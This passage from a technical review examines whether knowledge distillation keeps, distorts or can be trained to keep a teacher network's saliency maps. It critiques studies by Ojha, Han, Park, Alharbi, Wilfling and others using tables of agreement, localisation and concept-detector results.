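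This is good evidence that logit distillation, with no term for explanations in its loss, moves the student's heatmaps toward the teacher's, but much weaker evidence that they end up close to the teacher's. W measures how often the distilled student has the closer map, not how much closer it is. If the cosine rose from 0.70 to 0.71 on every image, W would be 100%, but an auditor would have gained almost nothing. At a W of 60%, the undistilled student would still have the closer map on 40% of images.

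Part of the gain might also come from better training rather than from the teacher's use of the image. The ResNet-18 distilled from logits was slightly more accurate than the undistilled one (71.0% against 70.0%), and the distilled students trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 90. Better-trained networks may have more similar heatmaps in general. The check with two seeds doesn't rule this out, since both of those students had the same accuracy and schedule.

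### Inherited weaknesses, invariances and biases

Ojha and colleagues found that distillation transfers not only the teacher's answers to the student but also many of its other properties. The table gives their results in percent.

| Test | Teacher → student | Undistilled | Logit | Hint | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by images made to fool the teacher | ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
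| Same | VGG-19 → VGG-11 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| Same | Vision transformer → ResNet-18 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| Same prediction after a colour change | ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 71.3 | 82.1 | 72.2 | 79.4 |
| Correct decisions based on shape, not texture | ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 21 | 50 | 24 | 25 |

The images in the first three rows are adversarial. The team used the teacher's gradients to compute tiny pixel changes meant to make the teacher misclassify them, then showed the students only the images that had fooled the teacher. Distilled students might be easier to fool in general, so the team also attacked the VGG-11 students with images made for an unrelated ResNet-18. Those fooled the undistilled student 69.0% of the time and the distilled ones only slightly more often, 70.5% to 70.7%. The distilled students had therefore picked up a weakness of their own teacher. This held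 even when the team chose distilled students that were no more accurate than the undistilled one, which answers the accuracy objection for this test, though not for the heatmaps.

This result is somewhat relevant to saliency maps because an adversarial change follows the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the pixels, and a plain gradient map shows something close to that gradient. If the same change also fools the student, the student probably shares some of the gradient.

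In the colour test, the teacher trained on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, but the students never saw such images. With an ordinary teacher, logit distillation raised the student's consistency only to 74.0%, so about 8 of the nearly 11 points came from what the colour-trained teacher had learned. Soft labels made without a teacher, by adding random noise to the true label, helped only marginally. These results suggest that regularisation alone does not explain the gain.

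The shape test used pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. The teacher had trained on photographs repainted in the style of various paintings, and 81% of its correct decisions followed shape. Changing what a student relies on can evidently lower its accuracy. When logit distillation gave the teacher's term a high weight, 50% of the student's correct decisions followed shape, but its accuracy fell to 61.5%, near the teacher's 60.2%. With a low weight, the student's accuracy held at 70.7%, but only 26% of its correct decisions followed shape.

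The teacher's faults carry over as well. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify gender from faces, using 4,000 images from each of six racial groups and none from a seventh. They chose the student's training images so that, without a teacher, it did about equally well on all seven groups. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy, but accuracy rose less for the group missing from the teacher's data.

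These effects weaken when the two networks have different designs. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did not pass on its adversarial weaknesses or its reliance on shape to a convolutional student. Logit distillation from VGG-19 to ResNet-18 raised prediction agreement only from 75.6% to 77.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Agreement on sketches, which neither network had trained on, rose from 33.6% to 37.6%.

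### Why untaught properties might transfer

Ojha and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A label shows which side of the teacher's decision boundary an input is on, while a probability also shows how far the input is from the boundary, and with enough of these distances the student can work out where the boundary is.

They prove this for a linear classifier with m features. If a student matches the teacher's score on m + 1 inputs,

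$$w_s^{\top}x_i+b_s=w_t^{\top}x_i+b_t,\qquad i=1,\dots,m+1,$$

and none of these equations is redundant, then the student's weights w and offset b must equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's score is 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and the training inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are −1, 2 and 1, so the labels are negative, positive and positive. A student with the score 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 gets all three labels right while ranking the two features the other way round. A student that has to reproduce the scores themselves can only arrive at 3, 2 and −1. In a linear model the gradient is simply the list of weights, so its saliency maps would then be identical to the teacher's.

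Matching the teacher's scores does not guarantee matching its weights when inputs are redundant. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the data, as in the earlier example, the scores determine only the sum of the two weights, so the student with reversed weights matches the teacher perfectly. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly duplicates of each other. A small student network may also be unable to match the teacher's scores.

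For neural networks the evidence is experimental. The team trained a teacher on three versions of a set of handwritten digits (the grey originals, digits on coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of photographs) and distilled it using only the grey ones. To compare decision boundaries, they drew planes through random triples of images and measured how much the two networks' predictions overlapped on each plane. For the coloured digits, the overlap with the teacher was 0.42 for the undistilled student, 0.67 after logit distillation and 0.80 after Hint training, and accuracy was 72.9%, 91.8% and 97.1% respectively. The student had inherited behaviour on images it had never seen, as the geometric account predicts. The teacher and student had the same architecture, which makes this a favourable case.

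Wu et al. (2023), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, set a stricter standard, that a good stand-in for the teacher should respond as the teacher does when an underlying factor of the data changes. They found that contrastive distillation and a loss that matches the networks' gradients often brought the student closer to the teacher, but transfer was still imperfect.

### Counting concept detectors

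Han and colleagues support the class-similarity account with a different kind of measurement. Network dissection counts how many units in a trained network respond to something people have a name for. A unit here is one feature map of a convolutional layer. The method needs images in which people have outlined every object, part, material, texture, colour and scene. For each unit, it finds the activation value that only the top 0.5% of its activations reach, enlarges the unit's map to the size of the image, and keeps the region above that value. It then compares this region R with the outlined region M of each concept:

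$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|R\cap M|}{|R\cup M|}$$

A unit counts as a concept detector if this ratio exceeds 0.05, which is a low threshold. Suppose a unit responds to 100 pixels and the dog covers 300. If 20 pixels overlap, the ratio is 20/380, or 0.053, and the unit qualifies as a dog detector even though 80 of the 100 pixels it responds to are outside the dog.

The team distilled ResNet-34 into ResNet-18 on ImageNet with alpha = 0.5 and T = 4, and trained the same small network with and without label smoothing for comparison. These are averages over three runs, for the last convolutional layer:

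| Detectors of | Undistilled | Label smoothing | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 146 | 107 | 155 |
| Scenes | 41 | 45 | 74 |
| Parts | 22 | 11 | 15 |
| Materials | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Textures | 60 | 51 | 65 |
| Colours | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All concepts | 275 | 219 | 312 |
| Accuracy (%) | 69.9 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Label smoothing and distillation both improved accuracy, but only distillation increased the number of detectors. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher's probabilities, which contain information about class similarity that the uniform distribution used in label smoothing lacks. The increase also appeared with five other forms of distillation, with other thresholds, and in other architectures.

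The breakdown by detector type fits the theory less well than the total does. Scene detectors account for 33 of the net gain of 37 detectors, while the number of part detectors fell. Han and colleagues attribute this to units in the distilled network covering more of the object and some of the background. Yet they treat the four extra scene detectors in the label-smoothed network as a symptom of scattered attention.

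The comparison with label smoothing also changes more than one variable, because the smoothed network used alpha = 0.1. The paper's appendix allows a closer match at alpha = 0.5 and T = 1, where the two losses differ only in the distribution blended with the label. In that setting, label smoothing lowers the number of detectors from the undistilled student's 275 to 255, while distillation barely changes it, at 277. The paper also measures class-similarity information directly, using the entropy of the probabilities within the true class's broader category. At the same alpha and temperature, this entropy is 2.90 for both the undistilled and distilled networks and 2.60 with label smoothing.

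Two further experiments give the account better support. In the first, with alpha at 0.5, raising the temperature from 1 to 16 exposed more of the similarity between classes to the student. The student's detector count rose from 277 to 343 with no gain in accuracy. In the second, the teacher had been trained with label smoothing, which erases some class similarity. A higher temperature recovers part of it, and as T rose from 1 to 4 the student gained detectores while its accuracy fell. The increase in detectors is therefore not just a by-product of higher accuracy.

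But none of these counts compares the student with its teacher. The ResNet-18 distilled from a ResNet-34 had 312 detectors, more than the 267 in a ResNet-34 trained on labels alone, so the student probably didn't gain detectors by copying the teacher's units. Two networks with the same number of detectors can also weight them quite differently in a prediction, and an attribution depends on those weights.

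The remaining tests by Han and colleagues are closer to measuring localisation accuracy. On synthetic images with a known distinguishing feature, distillation raised the precision of saliency maps from 0.30 to 0.35 and their recall from 0.50 to 0.58. On film reviews with a sentiment label for every word, a small version of the language model BERT assigned attributions that matched the labels slightly better after distillation, with a ROC-AUC of 0.720 instead of 0.689. These results support the claim that a student's explanations can improve. Explanations can improve and still move away from the teacher's, and Alharbi and colleagues did find inconsistent explanations after conventional distillation. In Czufarow and Babin's 2026 experiments, coarse attention transferred more readily than pixel-level structure.

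### UniCAM and "distilled" features

Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation*, try to isolate what distillation adds. Their method, UniCAM, compares the student with a base model, which has the same architecture but trained without a teacher. For a batch of images, it records how far apart the images are from each other in one layer of each network. After centring, this gives a table of distances P_s for the student and P_b for the base model. UniCAM then subtracts from the student's table the part that is a multiple of the base model's:

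$$U_s=P_s-c\,P_b,\qquad c=\frac{P_s\cdot P_b}{P_b\cdot P_b}$$

The dot denotes an inner product, so this amounts to removing one vector's component along another. If the student's table were (3, 4) and the base model's (1, 0), the remainder would be (0, 4). Weighting the remainder by gradients, as in Grad-CAM, turns it into a heatmap. The team calls this remainder the "distilled" features. Swapping the two networks gives the "residual" features, which the base model has and the student lacks.

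In example images of pets and diseased leaves, the distilled features mostly cover the animal or the damaged part of the leaf, and the residual ones spread into the background. To quantify this, the team passes only the region that each heatmap highlights through the network and measures how strongly the resulting features correlate with a numerical representation of the true label's name, which gives a relevance score from 0 to 1. Across two datasets, three distillation methods and four layers, the distilled features scored higher than the residual ones in 21 of 24 comparisons. But the scores are tiny. For logit distillation in the last layer, the distilled features scored 0.0060 and the residual ones 0.0043 on photographs of cats and dogs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they scored 0.0106 and 0.0090.

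The relevance result does not simply follow from the definitions. The subtraction does not favour relevant features, so the residual features could have scored higher, and in three comparisons they did. To that extent the result is independent evidence. But the features called "distilled" cannot show that the teacher's explanations carried over. The teacher and student in these experiments were both ResNet-50, and the teacher was also the base model, so a distilled feature was anything in the student that the teacher did not have. Adhane and colleagues themselves describe distillation as guided training, not copying.

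The subtraction also doesn't establish that the teacher caused the difference. Two ResNet-50s trained on the same labels from different seeds would also leave a remainder, and applying UniCAM to such a pair would show how large and how relevant that remainder normally is. The distilled networks were also more accurate, so their features could correlate better with the labels for that reason alone. A companion score for the similarity between student and base model is even harder to interpret. Low similarity in the early layers could mean that the student has learned better features, as the team infers, or that it has learned worse ones.

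In their most informative experiment, they distilled ResNet-101 into the much smaller ResNet-18 and trained a separate ResNet-18 without a teacher as the base model. In the last layer, the distilled features scored 0.0011 and the residual ones 0.0018, so the student had lost more relevant features than it gained. When they distilled ResNet-101 into a ResNet-50 first, and then distilled the ResNet-50 into the ResNet-18, the distilled features scored 0.0076. In *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation using Partial Information Decomposition*, Dissanayake, Hamman and colleagues (2025) suggest one reason why direct transfer can fail: a teacher's internal representations also encode information that is irrelevant to the task, and a small student that has to reproduce it has less capacity left for relevant information.

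## The case that distillation distorts explanations

The opposing case also rests on capacity. The usual distillation loss rewards a student for correct outputs, however it produces them, and a much smaller network may not have the capacity to produce them the way the teacher does. Park and colleagues argue that compression forces a network to fit its decision procedure into less space, so it replaces the standard procedure with shortcuts and hints that people can't interpret. For example, a teacher might recognise a bus from its windows, wheels and outline, while a student with an eighth as many feature maps might get similar probabilities from the road and a patch of red paint. The student's heatmap would then highlight the wrong places even though its label was correct.

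Some distilled networks work differently inside from their teachers. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) traced how a language model and its distilled student complete a sequence of numbers. One of the teacher's attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text, handled the step from a number to its successor, but the corresponding head in the student did not. The student had a close copy of another head, which links each numeral to earlier ones, and relied on it more heavily than the teacher did.

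Networks trained without distillation can also differ from the teacher. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compared 20 teachers, 20 distilled students and 20 baseline networks trained without distillation. The baselines learned many features that occur in only a small part of the data. The teachers learned fewer of these rare features and needed fewer features to reach the same confidence in a prediction. A distilled student's odd heatmap might therefore come from a difference that distillation failed to remove.

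### How far the maps move

Park's team measured the change on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs that can each contain several kinds of object. The teacher was VGG16, with 15.2 million parameters. The students had the same layers but a half, a quarter or an eighth of the channels, and the smallest had 0.29 million parameters. The students learned from the true labels and the teacher's outputs. The team also made smaller networks by pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network and trains the rest further. One pruned network lost 97% of its individual weights over 16 rounds, and another lost 70% of its channels in a single step.

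| Network | Mean average precision | Cosine with teacher's map | ROC-AUC (%) | Point accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91.8 | – | 88.8 | 80.2 |
| Student, half width | 83.8 | 0.705 | 82.5 | 72.0 |
| Student, quarter width | 81.3 | 0.650 | 80.6 | 68.9 |
| Student, eighth width | 76.9 | 0.563 | 78.7 | 67.3 |
| Pruned by weight | 87.4 | 0.790 | 84.1 | 75.4 |
| Pruned by channel | 83.8 | 0.764 | 80.0 | 75.3 |

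Mean average precision measures predictive performance, and it reaches 100 when the network ranks every image containing a class above every image without it. The other three columns describe Grad-CAM maps. Agreement with the teacher and localisation accuracy fall as the student gets narrower. The map's brightest pixel falls on the object in about four out of five images for the teacher and about two out of three for the smallest student.

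The decline also appears with other explanation methods. Park and colleagues repeated the localisation test on the eighth-width student with excitation backprop, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and relative attributing propagation (RAP), which pass a fixed total of relevance back from the output through the layers. Point accuracy fell by 8.5 points with excitation backprop, 12.1 with LRP and 12.6 with RAP, compared with 13.0 with Grad-CAM. ROC-AUC fell less evenly, by 10.1 points with Grad-CAM but only 3.7 with RAP. With RAP, the brightest pixel often moved off the object, even though the whole map still separated object from background nearly as well as before. These tests measured only localisation, so they don't show how closely the student's LRP or RAP maps resemble the teacher's.

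The paper's figures for distillation don't support its claim that explainability "can be completely destroyed even with matched performance". The smallest student's ROC-AUC of 78.7 is far above the chance level of 50, and its performance doesn't match the teacher's, because mean average precision fell by 15 points. In a remove-and-retrain test on the quarter-width student, removing the pixels that its map ranked highest hurt a new classifier's performance more than removing random pixels, so even the distorted maps evidently still highlighted informative parts of the image.

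Alharbi and colleagues measured agreement for students that were closer to their teacher in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 teacher classified 93.8% of the test images correctly. The student, VGG7, a seven-layer network with about a fifth of the teacher's parameters, reached 90.2% after logit distillation. Alharbi and colleagues also tried three methods that match the networks' hidden layers. Attention transfer matches where in the image a layer is most active, neuron selectivity transfer matches the patterns that individual units respond to, and activation boundary distillation matches which hidden units switch on. Students trained with these three methods scored between 89.4% and 90%.

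The comparison used SHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME, which hides patches of an image and fits a linear model to the changes in output. The distances below are mean squared errors between the teacher's and student's patch scores. The overlap percentages are based on the most important patches and on whether their scores have the same sign in both networks.

| Method | SHAP distance | Grad-CAM distance | LIME distance | SHAP overlap | Grad-CAM overlap | LIME overlap |
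|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit distillation | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 68.3 | 56.1 | 50.1 |
| Attention transfer | 0.040 | 0.239 | 0.014 | 67.9 | 52.1 | 44.3 |
| Neuron selectivity transfer | 0.037 | 0.246 | 0.015 | 67.6 | 58.6 | 44.4 |
| Activation boundary | 0.033 | 0.199 | 0.014 | 67.3 | 55.6 | 44.7 |

Logit distillation gave the smallest distance with all three explainers. Surprisingly, methods designed to copy the teacher's hidden layers did worse, though the large Grad-CAM gaps may be partly an artefact of mean squared error. This measure is sensitive to intensity, so a student with stronger activations could score badly even if it highlighted the same patches. Neuron selectivity transfer, for example, had nearly ten times the Grad-CAM distance of logit distillation but a slightly higher overlap. Attention transfer did better on cosine similarity, which is not sensitive to intensity.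 Park's team found that adding attention transfer to the half-width student's training raised cosine similarity from 0.705 to 0.788.

The overlap scores are also hard to interpret because the description by Alharbi's group fits two ways of calculating them. The score may be the share of the teacher's top patches that are also among the student's. The group's example pictures use the top two of each image's 19 patches, so a random pick of two would include any given teacher patch about 11% of the time, and an overlap of 50% would be substantial. Or the score may count matching signs only among patches that both networks ranked highly. Chance agreement would then be about 50%, and the LIME results would show no agreement beyond chance.

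The group compared explanations only where the teacher and student made the same prediction, which is one clear strength of the design because differences in the predicted class can't account for the distances.

### Separating distillation from size

The studies by Park's and Alharbi's groups compare a distilled student with its teacher, which doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Let A_d be the distilled student's average agreement with the teacher, and A_u the agreement of the same small network trained on labels alone. Then

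$$1-A_d=(1-A_u)-(A_d-A_u)$$

The left side is the disagreement that both groups measured. On the right, the first bracket is an undistilled student's disagreement, and the second is the agreement gained or lost through distillation. For Park's half-width student, the left side is 0.295. If an undistilled student's cosine were 0.60, the right side would be 0.400 − 0.105, and distillation would have brought the maps closer to the teacher's. If it were 0.80, the right side would be 0.200 + 0.095, and distillation would have moved them further away.

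Park's tables don't include a student trained without distillation, so either could be true. Alharbi and his co-authors trained one, and it was 89.2% accurate. They write that their own method's explanations are closer to the teacher's than that student's are, but their tables of explanation scores leave that student out.

Two studies that include the missing comparison with an undistilled student suggest that distillation increases agreement with the teacher. Ojha and colleagues found that distilled students' heatmaps were usually closer to the teacher's than an undistilled student's were. *Exploring the Relationship Between Compression and Explainability in Deep Learning*, a student project by Day, divided images into meaningful parts and measured how much each network relied on each part. The smaller the student, the more its reliance on these parts differed from the teacher's. Distillation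 consistently reversed some of this change, but not all of it when the gap in capacity was large. Day reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so the project adds only weak support.

Pretraining is another confound in Park's experiment. The teacher began with weights trained on ImageNet's million-plus photographs, while the students began with random weights and saw only the 5,717 training images in PASCAL VOC, so they had fewer examples as well as fewer channels. Point accuracy falls by 8.2 points from the teacher to the half-width student, which also lacks the pretraining. It falls by only another 4.7 points from there to the eighth-width student, although that step cuts the width by a factor of four instead of two. The effect of width need not be proportional, but one would expect this pattern if the lack of pretraining caused much of the drop.

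The results for the pruned networks also suggest that distillation distorts explanations. The network pruned by weight has 0.53 million parameters, about half as many as the quarter-width student, yet its maps agree much better with the teacher's (0.790 against 0.650). The student's lower agreement therefore can't be due only to its number of parameters. The network pruned by channel has almost the same mean average precision as the half-width student. Its maps are closer to the teacher's and its point accuracy is higher, but its ROC-AUC is lower. Both pruned networks kept some of the teacher's weights, including what those weights had learned from ImageNet, and the distilled students did not. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether keeping the weights helped or distillation did harm.

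Lower accuracy may also have made the students' maps worse. Park and colleagues scored each network only on the images it classified correctly, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network that gives the correct class a low probability may produce a more diffuse map than one that gives it a high probability. If the images the weaker networks classified correctly were also easier, the measured loss of localisation is probably smaller than the true loss.

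Of the experiments by Park's team, a pruning experiment on ImageNet came closest to changing a network's explanations without changing its accuracy. Removing 60% of the network's weights lowered its accuracy only from 73.37% to 73.31%, but the ROC-AUC of its heatmaps fell from 81.6 to 76.0. However, the heatmaps' cosine similarity with the original maps was still 0.975, and their point accuracy fell by less than a point. The high cosine similarity may be due to the photographs, most of which show a single object in the centre. The team did not try distillation on ImageNet because earlier work had found it difficult.

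Pruning may even improve explanations by another measure. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) found that moderate pruning of a ResNet-18 made its saliency maps sparser and more faithful. Park's team measured localisation and agreement with the original network. The findings don't contradict each other, because a pruned network's map can describe that network better while looking less like the original network's map. Czufarow and Babin warn against applying results from pruning to distillation, because pruning removes parameters from an existing network while distillation trains a new one.

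### Whether small networks have to take shortcuts

According to the shortcut account, ordinary distillation gives the student no reason to rely on the same evidence as the teacher, and a small network lacks the capacity to do so. Park's own results count against the second claim. When the team added explanation matching to training, the eighth-width student's cosine with the teacher rose from 0.563 to 0.842 and its predictions also improved, although the network still had 0.29 million parameters.

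*Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for students that need only a few of the teacher's classes. The method finds the parts of each hidden layer that matter for those classes and trains the student to match only those parts. Students trained this way produced pixel-level heatmaps closer to the teacher's than students trained with existing methods did. Some of the mismatch between teacher and student heatmaps after ordinary distillation must therefore come from the training objective, and a better objective can reduce it without a larger network.

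No experiment in the paper by Park and colleagues directly tests whether the students used shortcuts. One reviewer objected that the paper did not study why the maps change. Another suggested altering the highlighted areas to test whether a compressed network really is more sensitive to the wrong parts of the image. If a student's map highlights the road beside a bus, covering the road should lower the student's "bus" score more than the teacher's. Without such a test, a misplaced heatmap could mean that the student uses the road, or that Grad-CAM describes the student less accurately than it describes the teacher. The second reviewer also asked for error bounds, and found the team's repeated results convincing. Random variation between runs is therefore a less likely explanation for the changes than size or pretraining.

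### Comparisons between students of the same size

Wilfling and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant of the three to distillation itself, because they held the student's size fixed and varied only the soft-label weight. They distilled ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) into MobileNetV3-small (2.5 million) on 50 ImageNet classes, training the students on about 65,000 images at a temperature of 50. They tested Grad-CAM and three of its variants on two measures of faithfulness and two of localisation.

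Among the students, the undistilled ones consistently had the best localisation. Those trained on a mixture of labels and teacher probabilities had the worst, and those trained only on the teacher's probabilities did somewhat better. The teacher classified 81.5% of the images correctly, and the students averaged between 80.5% and 84.4%. The students trained only on the teacher's probabilities were the most accurate, but their explanations were worse than those of the undistilled students, and neither size nor a loss of accuracy can explain that.

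The finding that mixtures did worst is less secure, because the loss function printed in the paper lacks the usual T² factor. At a high temperature, with C classes and zero-centred logits, the gradient of the teacher term is approximately

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_{s,i}}\approx\frac{z_{s,i}-z_{t,i}}{C\,T^2}$$

With 50 classes and T = 50, the denominator is 125,000. If the student's logit for a class differs from the teacher's by 5, the gradient is 0.00004. The label term's gradient is the student's probability minus the target, which is 0.01 in size even when the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. If the two terms were weighted equally, the labels would have about 250 times as much influence as the teacher. With the T² factor, the teacher term's gradient would be 0.1, ten times the label term's.

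If the team trained with the loss as printed, the mixed students were nearly undistilled, and their explanations should have been about as good as the undistilled students'. They were worse, so either the code included the factor missing from the printed loss or something other than the teacher's influence lowered the scores. Students trained only on the teacher's probabilities avoid this problem because their loss has no label term to outweigh the teacher, and their accuracy shows that they learned well. The gap between these students and the undistilled ones is therefore the experiment's most reliable evidence against distillation. On three of the four measures, it was smaller than the gap for the mixed students.

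The results for faithfulness are weaker than those for localisation, and whether distillation appears to reduce faithfulness depends partly on the measure used. The teacher scored better than the students on monotonicity but poorly on the faithfulness estimate, although the two measures are closely related. The teacher wasn't trained on blacked-out images, which may partly explain this, but that wouldn't affect comparisons between students, where the two measures also give different results. Students trained only on the teacher's probabilities did better than those trained on the mixtures on the faithfulness estimate, but not on monotonicity.

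The four Grad-CAM variants also provide less support than four independent methods would, because three of them gave almost the same results and the fourth, Grad-CAM++, was unstable and generally did worse. The team presents its scores as box plots without significance tests and describes the study as small, with one pair of networks and one dataset.

Other comparisons between distilled and undistilled students of the same size give mixed results. Czufarow and Babin found that distilled students did worse on one measure of pixel-level localisation in every setting they tried, although coarse localisation sometimes improved. Han and colleagues found that distillation slightly improved the precision and recall of saliency maps on synthetic images. Wilfling's result is evidence that distillation can worsen localisation in some settings, but not that distilled students agree less with their teachers,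 because the team never directly compared the students' maps with the teachers'. The lower agreement and localisation in Park's experiment, and the distances in Alharbi's, are evidence about compressed networks, but they do not show whether distillation made the explanations worse or better.

A cleaner test would remove the difference in size. Researchers could take two full-width VGG16 networks with the same random starting weights, train one on the labels and the other on the labels and the teacher's probabilities, and compare both with the pretrained teacher. If the distilled network's maps were further from the teacher's than the other network's were, a lack of capacity could not be the reason. Repeating the test but starting both networks from ImageNet weights would show how much of the disagreement was due to the missing pretraining.

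## The case for training the student on the teacher's explanations

A third view treats agreement between the student's explanations and the teacher's as a property to train for, because matching outputs may not produce it. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, argue that explanations are becoming part of what a network has to provide, so distillation should preserve them along with accuracy. Methods of this kind usually add a term to the training loss:

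$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \beta\, D\big(E_t(x), E_s(x)\big)$$

L_pred is the ordinary loss on the labels, the teacher's probabilities, or both. E_t(x) and E_s(x) are the teacher's and student's attribution maps for image x, D measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of that difference. If the teacher's map for a husky highlights the face and the student's highlights the snow, the student must move its map to the face, as well as predict the correct probabilities, to get a low loss.

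### Attention transfer and Jacobian matching

The idea grew out of methods that aimed at accuracy. Attention transfer, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis proposed in 2017, trains the student's hidden layers to be active in the same places as the teacher's. It squares each feature map A^k in a layer and adds up the results:

$$M_{\text{act}}=\sum_k (A^k)^2$$

This map records where a layer is active, but not what it responds to. A cell gets a value of 9 whether its activation is 3 in a "fur" map and 0 in a "snow" map or the reverse. Park and colleagues point out that the map is also the same for every class, so the student can't learn from it why a region matters.

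Jacobian matching, from Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), works on gradients. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel, and each of its rows is a plain gradient saliency map for one class. In its simplest form, the added term is

$$D_{\text{Jac}}=\sum_c \big\lVert \nabla_x f_t^c(x)-\nabla_x f_s^c(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The earlier linear teacher has the score 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and the student has 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1. If the two inputs are always equal in the data, the outputs are identical, but the gradients (3, 2) and (2, 3) differ by (1, −1), so the added term is 2. Only a student with the teacher's weights brings it to zero. The drawback is the extra computation, since each class needs its own backward pass through the network, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

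Chormai and colleagues cite the study by Wu et al. as evidence that its gradient-matching loss improves the transfer of the teacher's mechanisms. A student can't pass the test used in that study by adjusting its gradients only on the training images.

### Matching Grad-CAM maps

Park's team wanted a target that depends on the class. Human-drawn outlines would work, but they are expensive and rare. The team had found that the teacher's maps fit such outlines better than a compressed network's maps, so it used the teacher's maps as a substitute. The added term is the normalised L2 distance between the teacher's map and the compressed network's map, which the team also used to score agreement.

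The sensitivity-weighted version compares Grad-CAM maps, whose weights come from the gradient of the class score. The equal-weight version uses the attention-transfer map M_act. A stochastic version starts from the sensitivity weights but randomly sets some of them to zero at each training step, which the team hoped would stop the student from superficially imitating the finished map. All three versions match only the last convolutional layer, and the two with sensitivity weights match only the class that the teacher ranks first, again to save backward passes.

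The results below are for the smallest student, the VGG16 with an eighth of the channels, on PASCAL VOC.

| Training | Cosine with teacher's map | Distance (× 100) | ROC-AUC (%) | Point accuracy (%) | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 0.563 | 44.1 | 78.7 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Equal weights | 0.652 | 34.9 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 79.6 |
| Sensitivity weights | 0.813 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
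| Stochastic | 0.842 | 19.5 | 88.1 | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| Teacher | – | – | 88.8 | 80.2 | 91.8 |

Attention transfer alone moved the map's brightest pixel back onto the object almost as often as the class-specific versions did, but it left the rest of the map much further from the teacher's. Most of the gain in cosine similarity came from the sensitivity weights.

The best cosine, 0.842, may be a misprint. It is the only value that doesn't fit the relationship between cosine and distance noted earlier, which would give a cosine of about 0.805 for a distance of 19.5. The stochastic version also had slightly lower cosines than the plain sensitivity-weighted one for the two wider students. Randomly dropping channels therefore has no clear benefit for agreement, although both versions improve greatly on 0.563.

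Park and colleagues also scored the same student with three attribution methods that played no part in its training.

| Attribution method | Point accuracy: teacher | Ordinary distillation | With matching | ROC-AUC: teacher | Ordinary distillation | With matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (matched) | 80.2 | 67.3 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 78.7 | 88.1 |
| Excitation backprop | 74.8 | 66.3 | 71.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
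| LRP | 65.5 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| RAP | 69.5 | 56.9 | 65.7 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 83.5 |

Matching recovered 92% of the lost point accuracy with Grad-CAM and between 58% and 88% with the other three methods. For ROC-AUC, it recovered 93% of the loss with Grad-CAM and between 50% and 77% with the others. The training therefore changed more than the Grad-CAM map, though the smaller recovery with the other methods suggests that part of the Grad-CAM gain is specific to that method. The comparison covers only localisation, so a student's LRP map could highlight the right object and still differ from the teacher's within it.

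### Predicted SHAP values as an extra input

Alharbi and colleagues propose XDistillation, which gives the student a prediction of the teacher's explanation as an additional input. The method has no term that compares the student's explanations with the teacher's.

The first step is to compute SHAP values for the teacher and add them up within each of the 19 superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The sum isn't necessarily the Shapley value that the superpixel would get as a single feature. For example, if the output rises by 1 only when three particular pixels are all present, each pixel gets 1/3, so a superpixel containing two of them sums to 2/3. Treated as one feature alongside the third pixel, the same superpixel would get 1/2.

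Next, the group trains a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then expands it, to output the teacher's patch scores instead of reproducing its input as autoencoders usually do. The group then freezes the autoencoder and joins its output to the features of an ordinary small classifier, just before the final layer. The classifier's training loss gives the labels a weight of 1 and the teacher's probabilities a weight of 0.1. A penalty on the weights of the joined layer is meant to give the predicted explanations more influence.

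| Agreement with the teacher on CIFAR-10 | Logit distillation | XDistillation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP distance | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Grad-CAM distance | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| LIME distance | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| SHAP overlap (%) | 68.3 | 70.5 |
| Grad-CAM overlap (%) | 56.1 | 62.0 |
| LIME overlap (%) | 50.1 | 54.4 |

The method was designed around SHAP, yet its gain in SHAP agreement is very small, and overlap improved most with Grad-CAM. The student also grew 27%, from 2.78 to 3.52 million parameters, while its accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.9%. On handwritten digits, the student more than doubled in size with no gain in accuracy. There is no comparison with an ordinary student of the larger size, so the extra parameters could account for all of these improvements.

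A small test with people was more favourable. Alharbi and colleagues covered parts of images and drew heatmaps of the resulting changes in class score for the teacher, the XDistillation student and a logit-distilled student. When 30 people chose the two most similar networks, 18 picked the teacher and the XDistillation student, compared with about 10 expected from guessing. But this is little evidence of how the classifier reaches its decision because, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object, the explanation and the prediction come from different networks.

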